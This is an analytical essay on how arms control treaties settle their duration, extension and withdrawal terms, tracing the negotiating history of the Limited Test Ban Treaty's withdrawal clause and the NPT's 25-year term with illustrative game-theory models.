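# Duration clauses in arms control treaties and the 1995 indefinite extension of the NPT

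## What a treaty's duration clause settles

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons. Every such treaty has to settle how long its promises last and what happens when that time is up. The provisions that do this form its duration clause and usually appear near the end of the text, among the final clauses. Helfer recalls in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that scholars long ignored the rules on leaving a treaty or dismissed them as boilerplate.

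A treaty's stated duration is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, had an initial term of 25 years and is still in force. Two treaties of unlimited duration ended because the United States withdrew from them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, ended in 2002, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the same two countries scrapped a whole class of missiles, ended in 2019.

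Part of the explanation is the number of parties. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves, but Helfer notes that a treaty with many parties generally stays in force for the rest. The NPT has about 190 parties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), which surveys older treaties to work out how limits on AI development might end, counts one state that has used the NPT's exit clause. That state is North Korea, whose 2003 departure many of the other parties do not recognise. The rest of the explanation is that "how long does it last?" contains several questions, which treaties settle in different combinations.

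### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty's text, on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains a trade between the two classes. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to share the technology for it. Under Article VI, all parties, including the five, also undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

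The two commitments in the NPT's bargain are unequal. Inspectors can check whether a country without nuclear weapons is diverting nuclear material to build them, but the disarmament commitment is a promise to negotiate, with no deadline.

### The questions inside "how long"

The *initial term* is the period for which the parties first commit themselves. It can be fixed, like the ten years of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It can also be unlimited, or indefinite, meaning only that the treaty has no end date. Parties to an unlimited treaty may still have a right to withdraw. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, sets out that right in the sentence directly after the one on unlimited duration. Graham argues in the 1989 article *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that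 states could accept unlimited terms in the early treaties partly because they could withdraw.

A fixed term raises the question of *extension*, meaning who may prolong the treaty and by how much. The United States and Russia could prolong New START by agreement, for no more than five years. The *default rule* determines what happens if the parties decide nothing. New START would then end, an arrangement known as positive renewal. Under negative renewal, a treaty continues unless the parties decide to end it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and guns of warships, came close to this, because after a minimum of about 14 years it continued until a party gave notice. The choice of default matters because a group of governments can decide nothing more easily than it can agree on a decision.

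The NPT shows how an unclear default can cause disputes. Article X.2 required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". It did not list ending the treaty as an option, but it also had no rule for a conference that failed to decide. In 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham, then general counsel of the US arms control agency, replied that without a decision it would continue indefinitely. The listed options favored Graham's position, but he had to supply the missing rule himself. He wrote in his own name, though the rule he chose was the one his government would have liked.

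*Review* is separate from extension, although under the NPT both happen at conferences. A review conference assesses how a treaty is working and cannot end it. Article VIII.3 allows NPT parties to hold one every five years. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* records that the 2015 conference and the next one both closed without an agreed outcome. Neither failure legally affected the treaty's duration.

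*Withdrawal* is the exit of one party, and the *notice period* is the time between its announcement and the moment it takes effect. A party that has given notice can still change its mind, as North Korea did in 1993, ten years before it left the NPT. Helfer reports a study by Koremenos and Nau that found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of 142 randomly chosen treaties, and in fewer than half of the security agreements. The most common notice periods are twelve and six months. Most withdrawal clauses require no explanation, but arms control treaties are an exception.

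*Suspension* means that a party stops performing its obligations while the treaty formally remains in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States and Russia both suspended participation in the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, the day the United States gave notice, and the treaty lapsed six months later, on 2 August.

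Finally, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree, which is called *termination by consent*. They often do this by concluding a new treaty on the same subject, as the United States and Russia did when New START superseded their Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty.

A treaty could also state a test that, once met, loosens its limits. Finke calls this a relaxation condition, or a termination condition if meeting it ends the whole agreement. The arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey end on a date or because somebody decides to end them, and none has a termination condition.

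### Terms and notice periods compared

The table sets out the main choices in nine treaties. START I was the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear forces. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 outlaws nuclear weapons, and no state that possesses them has signed it.

| Treaty | Initial term | Extension or default | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Runs on until a party gives notice | 2 years; one notice ends the treaty for all |
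| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Unlimited | None needed | 3 months |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years | Majority chooses indefinite or fixed extension; indefinite since 1995 | 3 months, with reasons, also to the UN Security Council |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | None needed | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | None needed | 3 months, also to the Security Council |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | None needed | 6 months |
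| START I (1991) | 15 years | 5 more years if the parties agree | 6 months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years | Up to 5 more years if the parties agree | 3 months |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Unlimited | None needed | 12 months; longer if the leaving state is in an armed conflict |

The terms of the Washington treaty, the biological weapons convention, the nuclear ban treaty and the two START treaties come from Finke's appendix, and the ABM notice period comes from NTI's *ABM Treaty*. Finke mistakenly lists six months' notice for the NPT, but Article X.1 sets three.

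The withdrawal terms in the last column affect how binding the durations in the second column are. A party to an unlimited treaty with three months' notice is, strictly speaking, committed for three months at a time, provided it is willing to declare that its highest interests are in danger. The Washington treaty had a fixed term and no such early exit, so on paper it bound its parties more tightly during its first 14 years than any of the unlimited treaties in the table.

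### The "supreme interests" clause

The usual withdrawal clause in arms control treaties dates from the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over ten days in Moscow in July 1963. Article IV, reproduced in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's "subject matter" have endangered its "supreme interests".

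The Americans had wanted a narrower right of withdrawal. Their earlier draft, which Averell Harriman and Fisher sent to Washington in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, let a party withdraw only if another party had broken the treaty or a state outside it had carried out a test of the prohibited kind. The withdrawing party also had to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice, and it had to give that notice between 60 and 120 days after the event. Harriman, who spoke for the American side, later explained that such a time limit would stop a government from using a long-past explosion as its excuse.

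Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no withdrawal clause. He argued that a sovereign state could always leave a treaty, and that a clause about breaches implicitly accused someone. Harriman answered that the Senate would not ratify a treaty without a withdrawal clause. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman offered to call it a "duration" clause, since "withdrawal" seemed to have unpleasant connotations for the Soviet side. Gromyko then proposed his own version, under which "extraordinary circumstances" would be enough to justify withdrawal.

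Officials in Washington disliked the phrase. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that senators would think a treaty illusory if a party could withdraw from it for reasons unconnected with testing. Ball added that the Soviet Union had justified its return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms. The next day Harriman asked Gromyko to replace the phrase with a reference to nuclear explosions. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* reports that Gromyko refused. He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without mentioning them, because everyone would understand what it referred to.

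The negotiators settled the wording of the withdrawal clause by changing the translation. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, Harriman proposed on 22 July to keep the Russian text and change "extraordinary circumstances" to "extraordinary events" and "contents" to "subject matter" in the English. This gave the Americans a link to the treaty's topic and let Gromyko avoid any mention of violators or explosions. Nobody defined an extraordinary event, and the state that wished to leave still decided whether one had occurred.

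The drafters of the NPT adopted this clause and made it somewhat stricter. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, identify two additions: the departing state must also notify the UN Security Council, and it must state which events it regards as having jeopardized its interests. Brazil objected to the first because the Council would include countries outside the treaty, and Romania wanted to drop the second. Egypt, by contrast, wanted to allow withdrawal only if a party had broken the treaty or an outsider was supplying nuclear weapons. On Nielsen and Simpson's reading, the Council can examine and judge a state's grounds for leaving but cannot veto its withdrawal. They also find little sign that the negotiators considered the possibility of a party leaving when nobody else had done anything wrong.

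### What general treaty law adds

Gromyko's argument that a state can always leave a treaty conflates the power to leave with the right to leave. American officials distinguished the two in their guidance to the delegation, given in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Every state has the power to abandon a treaty, but it has a right to do so only if another party violates the treaty, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal.

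The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, contains rules along these lines. Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all parties (FCDO, 1980). If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party that may withdraw on those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice. A treaty without a clause is therefore harder to leave, which partly justifies the American insistence on having one.

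Two other articles give a state grounds that do not depend on the treaty's own exit clause. Article 60 covers material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the injured one may then terminate or suspend it. If it has more, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This condition fits arms control well, since one state's secret rearmament alters the security of all the others.

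Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, is deliberately hard to use. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke the article if its own breach caused the change.

The Convention does not formally govern older treaties such as the NPT and the ABM Treaty, because Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them (*Vienna Convention of the law of treaties*, 2018). The same article preserves any rule that would bind states independently of the Convention, so parties to the older treaties can still use those rules to argue from breach or changed circumstances.

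In practice, the supreme interests clause is easier to use. A state that relies on breach or changed circumstances under the Convention must notify the others of its reasons, normally wait at least three months, and seek a peaceful settlement if anyone objects. Under the clause, it judges the facts for itself. President George W. Bush explained the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by pointing to how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse, which sounds very like the changed-circumstances argument in Article 62. But because the ABM Treaty had a withdrawal clause, the United States did not have to meet that article's tests.

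## Why states choose a fixed term or an unlimited one

A withdrawal clause, such as the one the United States used to leave the ABM Treaty, lets a single state leave a treaty that has become a bad bargain. A fixed term also offers a way out, but it releases all the parties on the same date, which they know when they sign.

Most agreements have an end date. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, reports this in *The Continent of International Law*, based on a random sample from the UN Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of treaties. The share is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Negotiators who want an end date have to write it in, since general treaty law does not supply one.

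These figures show that states often add end dates to their agreements. A common idea in the study of international relations, that a state makes its promises believable by limiting its own future choices, does not easily explain this. If believability depended only on such limits, the longest promise would be the most believable, and states would have little reason to add end dates so often.

### A fixed term as insurance

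Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats the end date as a kind of insurance. Unforeseen events may shift the gains from one party to another after a treaty is signed, and a government that fears being stuck on the losing side may refuse to sign. With a fixed term, its bad deal lasts only until the end date. In the model, states are more likely to choose a fixed term when they are more uncertain about their future gains and more averse to risk, and less likely when renegotiation is costly.

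An invented example shows how these variables interact. Suppose two states share 10 units of benefit in each term of a treaty, 5 each. After the first term a shock, equally likely to favour either state, changes the split to 9 and 1. An unlimited treaty locks in the new split, while a fixed-term treaty expires and lets the states return to 5 each, though negotiating uses up some of the benefit. Negotiation aside, the two treaties are equally good for a state that cares only about its average share, which is 5 either way, but a risk-averse state prefers the fixed term. If its satisfaction is the square root of what it receives, an even chance of 9 or 1 is worth the same to it as a certain 4, so it would give up as much as 1 unit to have the treaty reopened. If the shock only moves the split to 6 and 4, the gamble is worth about 4.95, and the unlimited treaty is better for that state if negotiating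 uses up more than about 0.05 units of its share.

Koremenos tested the predictions on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found strong support for them. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes the data set, which contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, 60 percent of them made under high uncertainty. Uncertainty counted as high if shocks could substantially change who gained, or if there was great doubt about how the agreement would work in practice. One set of coders judged this and a separate set recorded the clauses, which kept knowledge of the end date from influencing the judgement. The coders were still judging in hindsight, so someone classifying a coffee agreement from the 1960s could know how coffee prices behaved afterwards.

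Coffee is one of Koremenos's main examples. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. Because the agreement was temporary, all sides could accept quotas that some disliked, and they changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent under the 1983 agreement. The end date also made it easier for the United States to join. As a coffee importer, it had no economic reason to support a cartel, but it feared that unstable prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War.

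The insurance account partly fits arms control. Of the nine treaties compared in the table above, the three that capped the size of fleets or long-range nuclear forces (the Washington treaty, START I and New START) all had a minimum or fixed term. Like a coffee quota, a numerical ceiling can become lopsided as technology and budgets change. Treaties that banned an activity or a whole class of weapon mostly had unlimited terms. The exceptions to this pattern are the NPT, a ban with a 25-year term, and the ABM Treaty, which limited numbers of interceptors but had no end date.

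States probably accepted some unlimited terms because the treaties allowed them to withdraw, as Graham argued of the early treaties. Helfer cites the lawyer Richard Bilder's more general argument that a treaty with a limited duration or an easy exit has less need for other protections against risk. A right to withdraw does not fully replace an end date, though, because only an end date obliges all the parties to review the terms.

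### Finding out how a treaty works

Even without outside shocks, states may not know how a new treaty will work until they have tried it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this situation by treating a treaty as an "experience good", the economists' term for a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it. In the simplest version, two states choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. If they choose the shorter agreements, they observe the results of the first period, revise their beliefs and realign the division of gains. With an unlimited future, the states choose between a permanent agreement now and a trial period followed by a permanent agreement. They must also decide how long the trial should be.

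A trial helps only if the parties can interpret its results. Koremenos calls changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause "noise". For example, a coffee exporter whose income falls may not know whether its quota or a frost caused the loss. A fixed term becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the agreement itself increases, but less attractive as noise increases, because the parties would have to renegotiate without having learned much.

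Koremenos tests the model against the history of the NPT. When states negotiated the treaty, they did not know who would join, so they could not tell who would gain security from it or how much. They were also unsure how it would affect their economies and technological development, and how much it would hurt them politically. They adopted a long trial with periodic reviews, followed by a decision that could make the treaty permanent. Koremenos also finds evidence that the parties learned. For instance, some governments had feared that the treaty would obstruct European integration, and experience showed that it did not.

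This fits the model well, with two reservations. First, noise was surely high on the biggest question, whether the treaty prevented the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries also gave up or avoided such weapons because of their cost or because an ally protected them. The parties could learn more easily about membership and the burden of inspections. Second, the 25-year term could also have been a compromise between governments that wanted a permanent treaty and governments that did not, such as Italy, which argued against permanence in 1967. Such a compromise would produce much the same text as a deliberate trial.

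*Networked Nonproliferation*, a book about the NPT's extension, applies Koremenos's reasoning to the decision to join. It reports that states facing more severe threats were less likely to sign. This would be consistent with uncertainty about the future making states reluctant to bind themselves, but also with threatened states wanting to keep the option of building a bomb.

The learning model assumes that renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned but not any change in their bargaining power. This assumption matters a great deal for arms control because real renegotiations reflect both. Brazil, for example, lost quota share to competitors who had become stronger. Rising governments therefore want an end date, and a government that expects to decline has good reason to resist one.

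### Why a long commitment is harder to negotiate

In the 1980s, scholars of cooperation stressed the benefits of a long "shadow of the future". States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. Fearon (1998) accepts this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, but points out that states must first agree on terms, and that a long horizon makes agreement harder.

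Fearon's model has two stages. In the first, two states each hold out for the version of the agreement they prefer, and the lack of an agreement hurts both until one gives way. In the second, they carry out the agreement, and each is tempted to cheat. If either state detects cheating, cooperation ends for good.

Cooperation survives the second stage if

*rD* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

for both states. Here *r* is the rate at which states discount the future, so a low *r* means a long shadow. *D* is the time it takes to detect and answer cheating, *a* is the yearly gain from cheating, *c* is the yearly cost of having no cooperation, and *z* is the state's yearly benefit from the agreement. The state with the smaller benefit is the more tempted to cheat.

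The expected length of the first stage, if neither state gives way at once, is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* and *y* are the first state's yearly benefits under its own preferred deal and under its rival's, as shares of a total of 1.

The following numbers illustrate the trade-off and do not come from Fearon. Suppose an agreement gives the winner of the bargaining 0.75 a year and the loser 0.25, each state loses 0.25 a year without an agreement, and a state that cheats gets 1.5 a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, cooperation holds if the parties can detect and answer cheating within about 3.4 years, and they spend an expected 5 years bargaining. If the states are more patient, with a discount rate of 5 percent, they can sustain an agreement under weaker monitoring, with a delay in detection of up to about 6.7 years, but the expected bargaining time doubles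 to 10 years.

The difference between a good and a bad deal adds up over the years, so a state that expects to live with the terms for 50 years has more to gain by holding out than one that expects to live with them for five. Fearon extends the argument to cases where states expect to cooperate for only a limited time, such as when central banks act together to steady a currency. A fixed term should likewise weaken the incentive to hold out, because it reduces what each side can win in a single negotiation.

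In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) used a random sample of agreements in several fields to test whether finite durations shorten negotiations. Agreements without a finite duration took about twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. They conclude that negotiators can include an end date if they want a faster agreement and leave it out if they want a potentially more durable one.

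That advice goes somewhat further than the finding, because states do not assign end dates at random. Agreements with more parties or deeper commitments tend to take longer to negotiate, and if they are also more often unlimited, adding an end date to one of them might save much less than half the time. An unlimited treaty can also be negotiated quickly. The final talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty took ten days, although governments had by then discussed a test ban for years. Some of the time that a fixed term saves is spent later, since the parties have to bargain again when the term ends, and by then each of them can threaten to let the agreement lapse.

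States also draw on their earlier agreements when they negotiate a new one. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that theories of treaty design neglect the existing and past agreements between the same states. If states design agreements deliberately to make their commitments credible, designs that worked before should influence the next ones. New START looks like an example, since it kept START I's optional five-year extension and only shortened the initial term. Its drafters may have chosen that form because the future was uncertain, or because both governments were already familiar with it. If a statistical test treats every agreement as independent of earlier ones, researchers could mistake habit for a response to uncertainty.

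### The last-period problem

The best-known theoretical objection to fixed terms is that states have no reason to comply just before the end. The following example, whose numbers are again only illustrative, shows why this could undermine a treaty long before its last day, and when it need not.

Two states limit their weapons under a treaty that runs in successive terms. Each state gets 3 per term while both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 for that term and the victim gets 0. The treaty then collapses, and each state gets 1 in every later term. If both cheat at once, each gets 1 immediately.

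If both states know the current term is the last, cheating brings each of them 5 instead of 3 when the other side complies, and 1 instead of 0 when it cheats. No later term remains in which to punish cheating, so both cheat. In the term before that, both can foresee that they will get 1 in the last term whatever they do now. Complying now would bring no later benefit, so they cheat in that term too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier term, so a known end date leads both states to cheat from the day they sign, however many terms the treaty has.

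Now suppose that the treaty may be renewed at the end of each term, and that the states fall back to 1 each if it is not. Call the probability of renewal *p*. Let *d* be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit received a term later. Compared with collapse, restraint brings each state 2 extra units per term for as long as the treaty lasts, and this stream is worth 2/(1 − *pd*) today. Cheating brings 4 extra units, once. Restraint is at least as good if 2/(1 − *pd*) ≥ 4, which means that

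*pd* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an 80 percent chance of renewal, *pd* is 0.72. The benefits of restraint are then worth about 7.1 in total, compared with 4 from cheating. If the chance of renewal falls to 50 percent, *pd* is 0.45, the benefits of restraint are worth only about 3.6, and the state does better by cheating.

An unlimited treaty also has a *p*, the probability that nobody withdraws. In this example, a ten-year treaty with an 80 percent chance of renewal deters cheating as well as an unlimited treaty with a 20 percent chance that somebody leaves in any decade. Expectations about whether cooperation will continue matter more here than the wording of the clause. They can also be self-fulfilling. If governments begin to doubt that a treaty will be renewed, they may abandon restraint before the renewal decision. Parties that want to keep a fixed-term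 treaty therefore have a reason to agree on its extension early.

However, states often comply until a treaty's last day, which the argument from a certain end date cannot explain. The numerical limits in New START, for example, appear to have held until the treaty expired in 2026. One reply is that a treaty's last term is seldom the last round of the game, because the parties still have to deal with each other afterward. They may want a successor treaty, as the coffee exporters did three times, or they may need each other's cooperation on something else.

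Another reply is that a state that cheats late in an arms control treaty probably cannot get the full payoff of 5. Missiles and warships take years to build, so a government that may lawfully start next month gains very little by starting secretly this month. In the example, a state that cheats for only the last tenth of a term gains a tenth of the difference between 5 and 3, or 0.2. Good monitoring has a similar effect, because it leaves only a short period at the end in which cheating could go unpunished. A strict game theorist could argue that cooperation still unravels from that short period, but with so little to gain, the prospect of modest damage to its reputation would be enough to deter a government from cheating.

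Koremenos's work suggests a third reply, that an approaching end date can make compliance easier. In the 2001 model, breaking an agreement harms the state that does it, and Koremenos argues that states seldom break agreements partly because they chose terms that would keep the temptation low. A government that dislikes its bargain has less reason to break it if the bargain ends in two years anyway.

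These replies seem strong enough to show that a fixed term does not doom a treaty, but they do less to answer a related worry about compliance. Helfer notes that states have less incentive to invest in compliance when they fear their partners will leave, and the same should hold when they expect a treaty to lapse. If the treaty allows it, a government can keep its production lines open and its designs up to date while staying within every limit until the last day, and a count of violations would not include this.

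### Intended duration and actual survival

One way to approach the question is to compare how long agreements last, and the legal scholar Julian Nyarko did something similar for the international agreements of the United States. Under U.S. law, treaties need the Senate's consent and executive agreements do not. Using agreements from 1982 to 2012, Nyarko measured how soon each kind dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the official U.S. list. Treaties lasted longer, and Nyarko concluded that they signal a more serious commitment.

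Koremenos replied that this method confuses how long an agreement lasted with how reliable it was. In Koremenos's view, an agreement that ends on the date its parties chose has not failed, just as medical treatment has not failed when a patient stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed. Among the 76 agreements in the sample that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have an end date. Nyarko controlled for subject, partner country and president, among other things, but not for intended duration.

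Counting each agreement separately can also make lasting cooperation look like several short-lived arrangements. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on the sale of surplus American farm produce. All four included cotton, but some of the later ones left out tobacco and tallow, and the total value rose and fell. The two governments cooperated throughout the decade and adjusted the terms as markets changed.

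Even if researchers counted whole series of agreements, they would still face a selection problem, because states choose terms according to the trouble they expect. Suppose there are 50 cooperative arrangements in volatile fields and 50 in calm ones. In the calm fields, 90 percent survive for 20 years whatever their duration clauses. In the volatile fields, 50 percent survive that long under renewable fixed terms, but only 30 percent would under unlimited terms. If states use fixed terms only in the volatile fields, researchers will find that 50 percent of fixed-term arrangements survive, against 90 percent of unlimited ones. Fixed terms will look harmful, even though they saved ten arrangements in this example.

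Fearon identifies another selection effect, which operates before any agreement exists. States that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously over it. Existing treaties therefore come disproportionately from cases where the parties thought they could monitor and enforce the terms. A good record of compliance among them is weak evidence of how the same clause would work where monitoring is poor.

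A vague permanent treaty can also stay in force for decades partly because it demands so little that no state gains much by leaving. Koremenos argues that the United States may accept some unlimited human rights treaties because they are vague and require hardly any change in its behaviour. The coffee agreements had end dates, but they arguably committed the United States to depart much further from its usual policy.

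Comparing the same treaty under different durations would help separate the effect of a duration clause from the reasons for choosing it. The NPT comes fairly close to allowing this, since it ran for 25 years with a decision on its future ahead and has run indefinitely since 1995. But the parties chose the change themselves, just after the end of the Cold War, when much else in nuclear politics was also changing.

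## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty got a 25-year term

The first drafts of the NPT had no end date. The treaty would "remain in force indefinitely" under the American draft of 17 August 1965, and the Soviet draft of 24 September used the phrase "unlimited duration", taken from the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Both drafts let a party withdraw to protect its supreme interests. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty in Geneva. They argued for years about inspections and NATO's nuclear arrangements, but both wanted the treaty to be permanent. The pressure for a time limit came from countries that would have to give up the option of building nuclear weapons, and some of the most persistent were American allies.

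### The "eight months pregnant" argument

When the United States consulted its allies in early 1967, Italy and Japan suggested that a party should be free to leave if the nuclear powers made no progress towards disarmament within five years. According to a history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Italian ambassador that the Soviet Union would not negotiate on this, and remarked that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation. The Americans tried to address the concern with a review conference after five years, where dissatisfied governments could complain, though it gave them no new way to leave the treaty.

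Italy tried again that summer with three formulas that tied withdrawal to the review conference. Under the first, parties that raised no objection after the conference would count as having confirmed their membership. The second let a party leave without giving reasons if it gave notice within six months of the conference. The third gave that right only to a party that thought the treaty's purposes or provisions had still not been fulfilled.

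At a meeting on 5 July, recorded in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967), American officials replied that the exit Italy proposed would in effect make the NPT a five-year treaty. They argued that the NPT was taking so long to negotiate that a replacement would probably come only after a gap, perhaps too late to stop new nuclear powers from emerging.

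They also worried about what governments would do before the five years were up. Rinaldo Petrignani, an Italian diplomat, thought that inspections would make the parties comply until then. Robert Kranich, of the American agency, answered that the treaty would ban making nuclear weapons but not preparing to make them. A party could lawfully run power reactors and stockpile plutonium, and inspectors could object only if it diverted material to weapons. If the treaty might soon end, a government unsure of its neighbours' intentions would have reason to do all the permitted work in advance, and so would its neighbours. Petrignani said that he now understood the "eight months pregnant" argument, which he had never quite understood before.

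This form of the last-period problem requires no cheating, because a state can do the slow preparatory work legally and wait for the ban to end. But a party to a permanent treaty can make the same preparations and then use the three-month withdrawal clause. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents, includes a State Department analyst's warning to this effect, written before the treaty opened for signature. An end date is still worse in one respect, because it frees all the parties at once and none has to claim an emergency.

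### The iron corset and the steel corset

The superpowers kept unlimited duration in the identical drafts they submitted on 24 August 1967. Italy attacked it in Geneva on 24 October. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967) records the Italian delegate, Caracciolo, saying that it was "not the lot of man to pledge eternity" and that very few ordinary treaties had survived even one generation. He argued that a promise so remote from experience would make the treaty less credible. Future generations would live with very different technology, he said, and an "iron corset" that could not adjust to changing conditions might burst. He preferred a "steel corset", which would hold better because it was more flexible. He added that some countries might also have constitutional difficulties with a treaty that had no end.

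According to Caracciolo, defenders of unlimited duration had argued that non-nuclear countries would not have time to become true converts to nuclear disarmament if the treaty expired too soon. He accepted that a very short term might have this drawback, but thought the drawbacks of an unlimited term were equally serious.

His amendment gave the treaty a term of X years and renewed it automatically for every party that had not given notice six months before the term expired. He left X open so that other delegations could express their views, but thought it should not exceed the term of most ordinary treaties. In the wording that Graham quotes, each renewal would last as long as the first term. This negative renewal applied to each party separately. A government could leave at the end of a term without an emergency, and the treaty would remain in force for the others.

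Graham thinks the amendment would have reconciled the two sides, since the treaty would have continued without a common end date. The American position in July suggests a less favourable view, because any party could have left freely at each renewal date, and a nervous government could still have prepared for its neighbour's departure. Much would have depended on X, the number of years between renewal dates. States might never have stopped preparing if X were five, but they would have had little reason to start until late in the term if it were 25.

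Other governments wanted a time limit for their own reasons. In a note that Graham quotes, the Swiss government said it could hardly conceive of an unlimited commitment in a field as fast-moving and unpredictable as nuclear science. It proposed a definite period, after which a conference would decide on renewal. It argued that the nuclear powers could use that period to limit their armaments, and that if they failed, other states could not be expected to commit themselves permanently. Nielsen and Simpson report that West Germany and Italy were concerned that NATO might dissolve and leave them unprotected, and wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force. Canada, by contrast, supported the American position, and Egypt told the committee in March 1967 that it favoured indefinite duration.

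### The Soviet text of January 1968

By December 1967 the superpowers had agreed on several changes to the draft, but not on the treaty's duration. The United States had proposed a conference after 25 years, followed by an explicit right for each party to denounce the treaty. According to a declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State, the Soviet delegation replied in mid-January 1968 with the text that became Article X.2, which included the 25-year conference but omitted the two American sentences on individual exit.

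Adrian Fisher, the American negotiator, objected to the cut. He argued that a party wanting to leave after 25 years would now have to rely either on the will of the majority or on the supreme interests clause, and that using the clause for this purpose would weaken its meaning. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, replied that one article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described a withdrawal.

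In July, American officials had told Italy that letting a country leave the treaty without an emergency was dangerous. They now defended such an exit, though after 25 years instead of five. The Soviet text replaced that exit with a collective decision.

The committee was about to reconvene, and Fisher did not expect the Soviets to change their minds in the two days that remained. He recommended submitting their clause while telling them that Washington might still propose changes. Moscow approved the package on the morning of 18 January, and the two delegations submitted identical texts that afternoon. The clause was only a few days old, and the United States had expressly declined to commit itself to it, but it went into the treaty unchanged, and lawyers later examined it word by word.

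The National Security Archive's documents describe the Italian foreign ministry as shocked by the sudden submission. On 20 February Italy asked for a right to withdraw every 25 years, which would have restored much of what the Soviets had removed. Spain wanted a 20-year term, and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, had sought a much shorter one. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected to giving up the nuclear option for even 25 years without knowing how the situation in the region would develop. The American delegation told the committee that the treaty had to last long enough to be a stable foundation for nuclear disarmament.

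### Could the treaty lapse without a decision?

Article X.2 allowed the conference to continue the treaty indefinitely or to extend it for one "additional fixed period" or several such "periods". The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, so the conference was due in 1995, although Graham thought it could meet as late as 4 March 1996.

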